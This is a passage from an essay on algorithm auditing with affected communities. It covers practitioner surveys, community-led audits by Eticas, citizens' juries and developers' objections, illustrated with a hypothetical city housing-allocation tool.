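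Earlier interviews give more direct evidence, because practitioners described what happened to real findings. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 12 practitioners from nine companies, all of whom had involved users in testing. One team was building a model to predict who would donate money. After talking to past donors from minority backgrounds, it realised that its database favoured privileged groups and changed how it defined the problem and developed its models. This is the practitioner's own account, and nobody outside the company checked the result, but it shows that people without formal power can sometimes change a system's purpose.

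Others had less success. All 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to persuade colleagues and managers. When developers asked one practitioner what percentage of users disliked the recommendations, she or he could offer only a complicated story, which a product manager called "distracting and counterproductive". This practitioner also struggled to get resources for tests with marginalised communities, because data scientists wanted large-scale evidence first. That evidence did not exist, since the company had never counted these communities as users.

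The practitioners knew that the most valuable report might come from the one person who disagreed with everyone else. A better reporting form, like WeAudit's, can help that person explain the problem, but a manager who wants percentages may still ignore the report.

### Why firms stop at their own users

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, the survey of 130 AI practitioners, shows how far companies usually go.

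| Group | Said their system affected it | Involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | | 58% |
| People affected who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

About two thirds of the 32% left out affected non-users, even if every practitioner who involved them was among that 32%. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group, though with so few cases the survey could have missed a modest difference.

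Commercial interest explains much of this pattern. The practitioners' most common reason for involving people was to understand their needs (58%), while 48% wanted to make the product easier to use and only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. A company that ignores its users may lose sales, so the supplier of a ranking tool has a reason to satisfy the city's housing officers. It has little reason to consult B, because the city buys the tool and housing applicants don't.

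The findings can also be unwelcome. Eight of the ten practitioners interviewed after the survey said what participants want may conflict with their employer's commercial interests, and seven said it may contradict what managers or colleagues already believe. One practitioner had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

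Another, more innocent explanation is that affected people can be harder to involve than users, as Cooper and Zafiroglu's interviewees often found. A company has its users' email addresses but may have no contact with the people its customers make decisions about.

Reports from companies that develop general-purpose models show a similar pattern. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64 on a scale from 0 to 3 for detail about social impacts such as bias and privacy. The comparison favours outsiders because the researchers found the outside work by searching for evaluations of these impacts. The trend within companies is more revealing. Meta described its bias tests in detail for several early models but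 only vaguely for the latest one in the sample. A developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us".

These accounts support the suspicion in the fourth view that findings lead to changes mainly when they suit the company. They also suggest remedying this with legal duties and with tests that the company does not control.

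### Audits that start with the community

The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, has developed a method for auditing AI systems with the communities they affect. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes how auditors and an affected community choose a system together, work out whom it affects, find out what data they can legally obtain, and design the study. After analysing the data, they write recommendations. The developer doesn't decide what question the audit asks or when the results are published. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise the partners to plan from the start how the community will use the results, for example in a lawsuit or a campaign to change policy.

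Their three cases show what community organisations can contribute.

| System | Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend | Iridia, which defends prisoners' rights | Identified the people to interview, won their trust and carried out interviews |
| Azul, which sets life insurance prices from a scan of the customer's face | Cedown Jerez, which supports people with Down syndrome | Recruited people to donate data |
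| Ride-hailing apps | Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which works with Roma people | Supplied the locations of Roma settlements, which official records lack |

The RisCanvi audit found that the prisoners whose lives the system affected knew the least about it. Prison workers said that they did not know how it worked or feel able to contradict its estimates. Testing only the system's outputs would have missed this. But Galdon-Clavell and colleagues do not report any changes by the prison service or the insurer, and the ride-hailing audit was still unfinished in January 2025. The auditors could publish their findings because they were independent, but they had no authority over the operator.

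Calling an audit "community-led" can also overstate the community's role. Community members mainly advise and observe in three of the seven research methods that Eticas lists. In the Azul audit, people with Down syndrome took part by donating data. An organisation representing a community may help run an audit while most of the community's members only supply information.

Eticas borrows from social audits, an older practice in which the people affected by an organisation's conduct, such as workers in the global food industry, help to examine it. Social auditors are expected to do research with people instead of on them, and to use it to hold someone to account. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues treat social audits as a model but give no example of one that changed an AI system.

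A tenants' union could start such an audit of the housing tool without the city's permission. In the European Union, applicants could each ask for a copy of their personal data, as Eticas recommends, and the tenants' union could compare the copies. This might reveal that applicants without county records all have low scores.

### Citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a temporary panel of residents, chosen at random to reflect the population. Its members hear from experts on a public issue, discuss it and draft recommendations together. Unlike the simulated jurors in Gordon and colleagues' software, they can change each other's minds. The method suits questions that involve competing values and have no clear right answer. An OECD database lists 733 such panels up to 2023, though few have dealt with AI.

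In *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026), a jury of about 20 Brussels residents considered an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a shortage. The jurors listed the households to supply first, ranked a set of values, and set conditions for protecting those values. These results are concrete, but no operator could adopt or reject them because the system did not exist.

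Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to prepare the jury, conclude that it let people without expertise be heard. But they also find that the process narrowed the problem, discouraged other kinds of knowledge and risked producing advice as generic as the experts' principles it was meant to improve on. Much of the narrowing can happen before the jurors arrive. The researchers and a hired organiser agreed on the question, the scenario and the expert witnesses, and the scenario assumed that software would decide who got electricity. A juror who preferred a rota run by neighbours would have had to argue against that premise.

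The city could make the same mistake with the housing tool by asking "How should the tool treat people without records?", which presupposes that the city will keep the tool. If the city instead asked "How should the city share out 20 flats among 400 applicants?", the jury could reject the tool. That question still fixes the number of flats at 20, and a juror may reasonably ask why there are so few. Every jury needs some limit to finish, but the city could let jurors change the question on the first day and publish the original wording beside theirs.

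Juries normally make recommendations, so even a better question would not give the jury power over the decision. The city council would have to promise in advance to accept the jury's recommendations, or at least to respond to each one publicly.

### The developers' reply

Developers have four main objections to sharing control: the cost, the need for confidentiality, conflicting demands and malicious reports.

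Limited time and resources are a serious obstacle, which practitioners often mentioned in the earlier research that the 2025 survey summarises. But collecting reports can be quick. WeAudit's 45 students spent a total of 30 hours on the individual task and produced more than five reports an hour. However, students in a classroom are much easier to reach than people like B, and somebody still has to read, check and act on the reports. Limited time and resources are a good reason to keep a test small and well planned, but they don't explain why practitioners involved users so much more often than other affected people.

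Confidentiality concerns both the supplier's secrets and other people's privacy. One practitioner in the 2023 interviews feared that showing testers too many details of a model would help competitors. That is a small concern when testers only type requests and look at the results, as WeAudit's testers did, but a larger one when they need to see data or error rates, as they would with the housing tool. Nobody should learn about A's hospital visits in order to test his rank, so the city could use invented applicants for most cases. A confidentiality agreement would protect the supplier, but if it also stopped testers from ever describing a fault in public, they would lose their main way of getting it fixed.

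Developers are right that people make conflicting demands. One team in the 2023 interviews found that users disagreed about what counted as a suitably diverse set of recommendations. In the WeAudit study, though, the most common problem with low-scoring reports was that they were unclear, and the researchers found less sign of real disagreement. The main question crowdworkers were asked was about understanding a report, so the study could easily have missed some conflicts. Where a conflict is real, as between A and B, the developer or the city already settles it whenever the tool produces a ranking. Consulting people doesn't create the conflict, and an official who has heard both sides can at least give reasons for the choice.

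There is very little evidence on malicious reports, and none of these studies measured how many reports were dishonest. Six of the 12 practitioners in the 2023 interviews raised concerns about damage to their company's reputation. One described an actual case in which users looked for the worst possible output and turned it into a story for social media instead of reporting it to the company. The practitioner did not say that the output was fake, though the users' behaviour may have been unfair to the company. True reports can also be embarrassing, and rerunning the case would expose many false ones.

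Publicity also seems to be one of the few things that make companies act, judging by the practitioners' remarks about Twitter and bad press. If testers had to stay silent, companies would have less reason to listen to them.

In 2023, Deng and colleagues suggested a compromise borrowed from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw often tell the company first and publish only if it fails to fix the problem by a deadline. The refuge could likewise send case H-07 to the city and give it 60 days. The city would have time to check the fault, and the refuge would keep the right to go public.

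A deadline works best for people who can attract attention. Eight of the 12 practitioners in the 2023 interviews said that companies favour some users' reports over others. One admitted that the business team would put concerns from a large group at a major research institute before those of one community college user, and called this the users' "yelling power". The refuge might get a newspaper to cover case H-07, but B, who is hiding from her partner, can't safely give an interview. Her report would count as much as anyone's only if a rule required the city to answer every confirmed fault, whoever found it.
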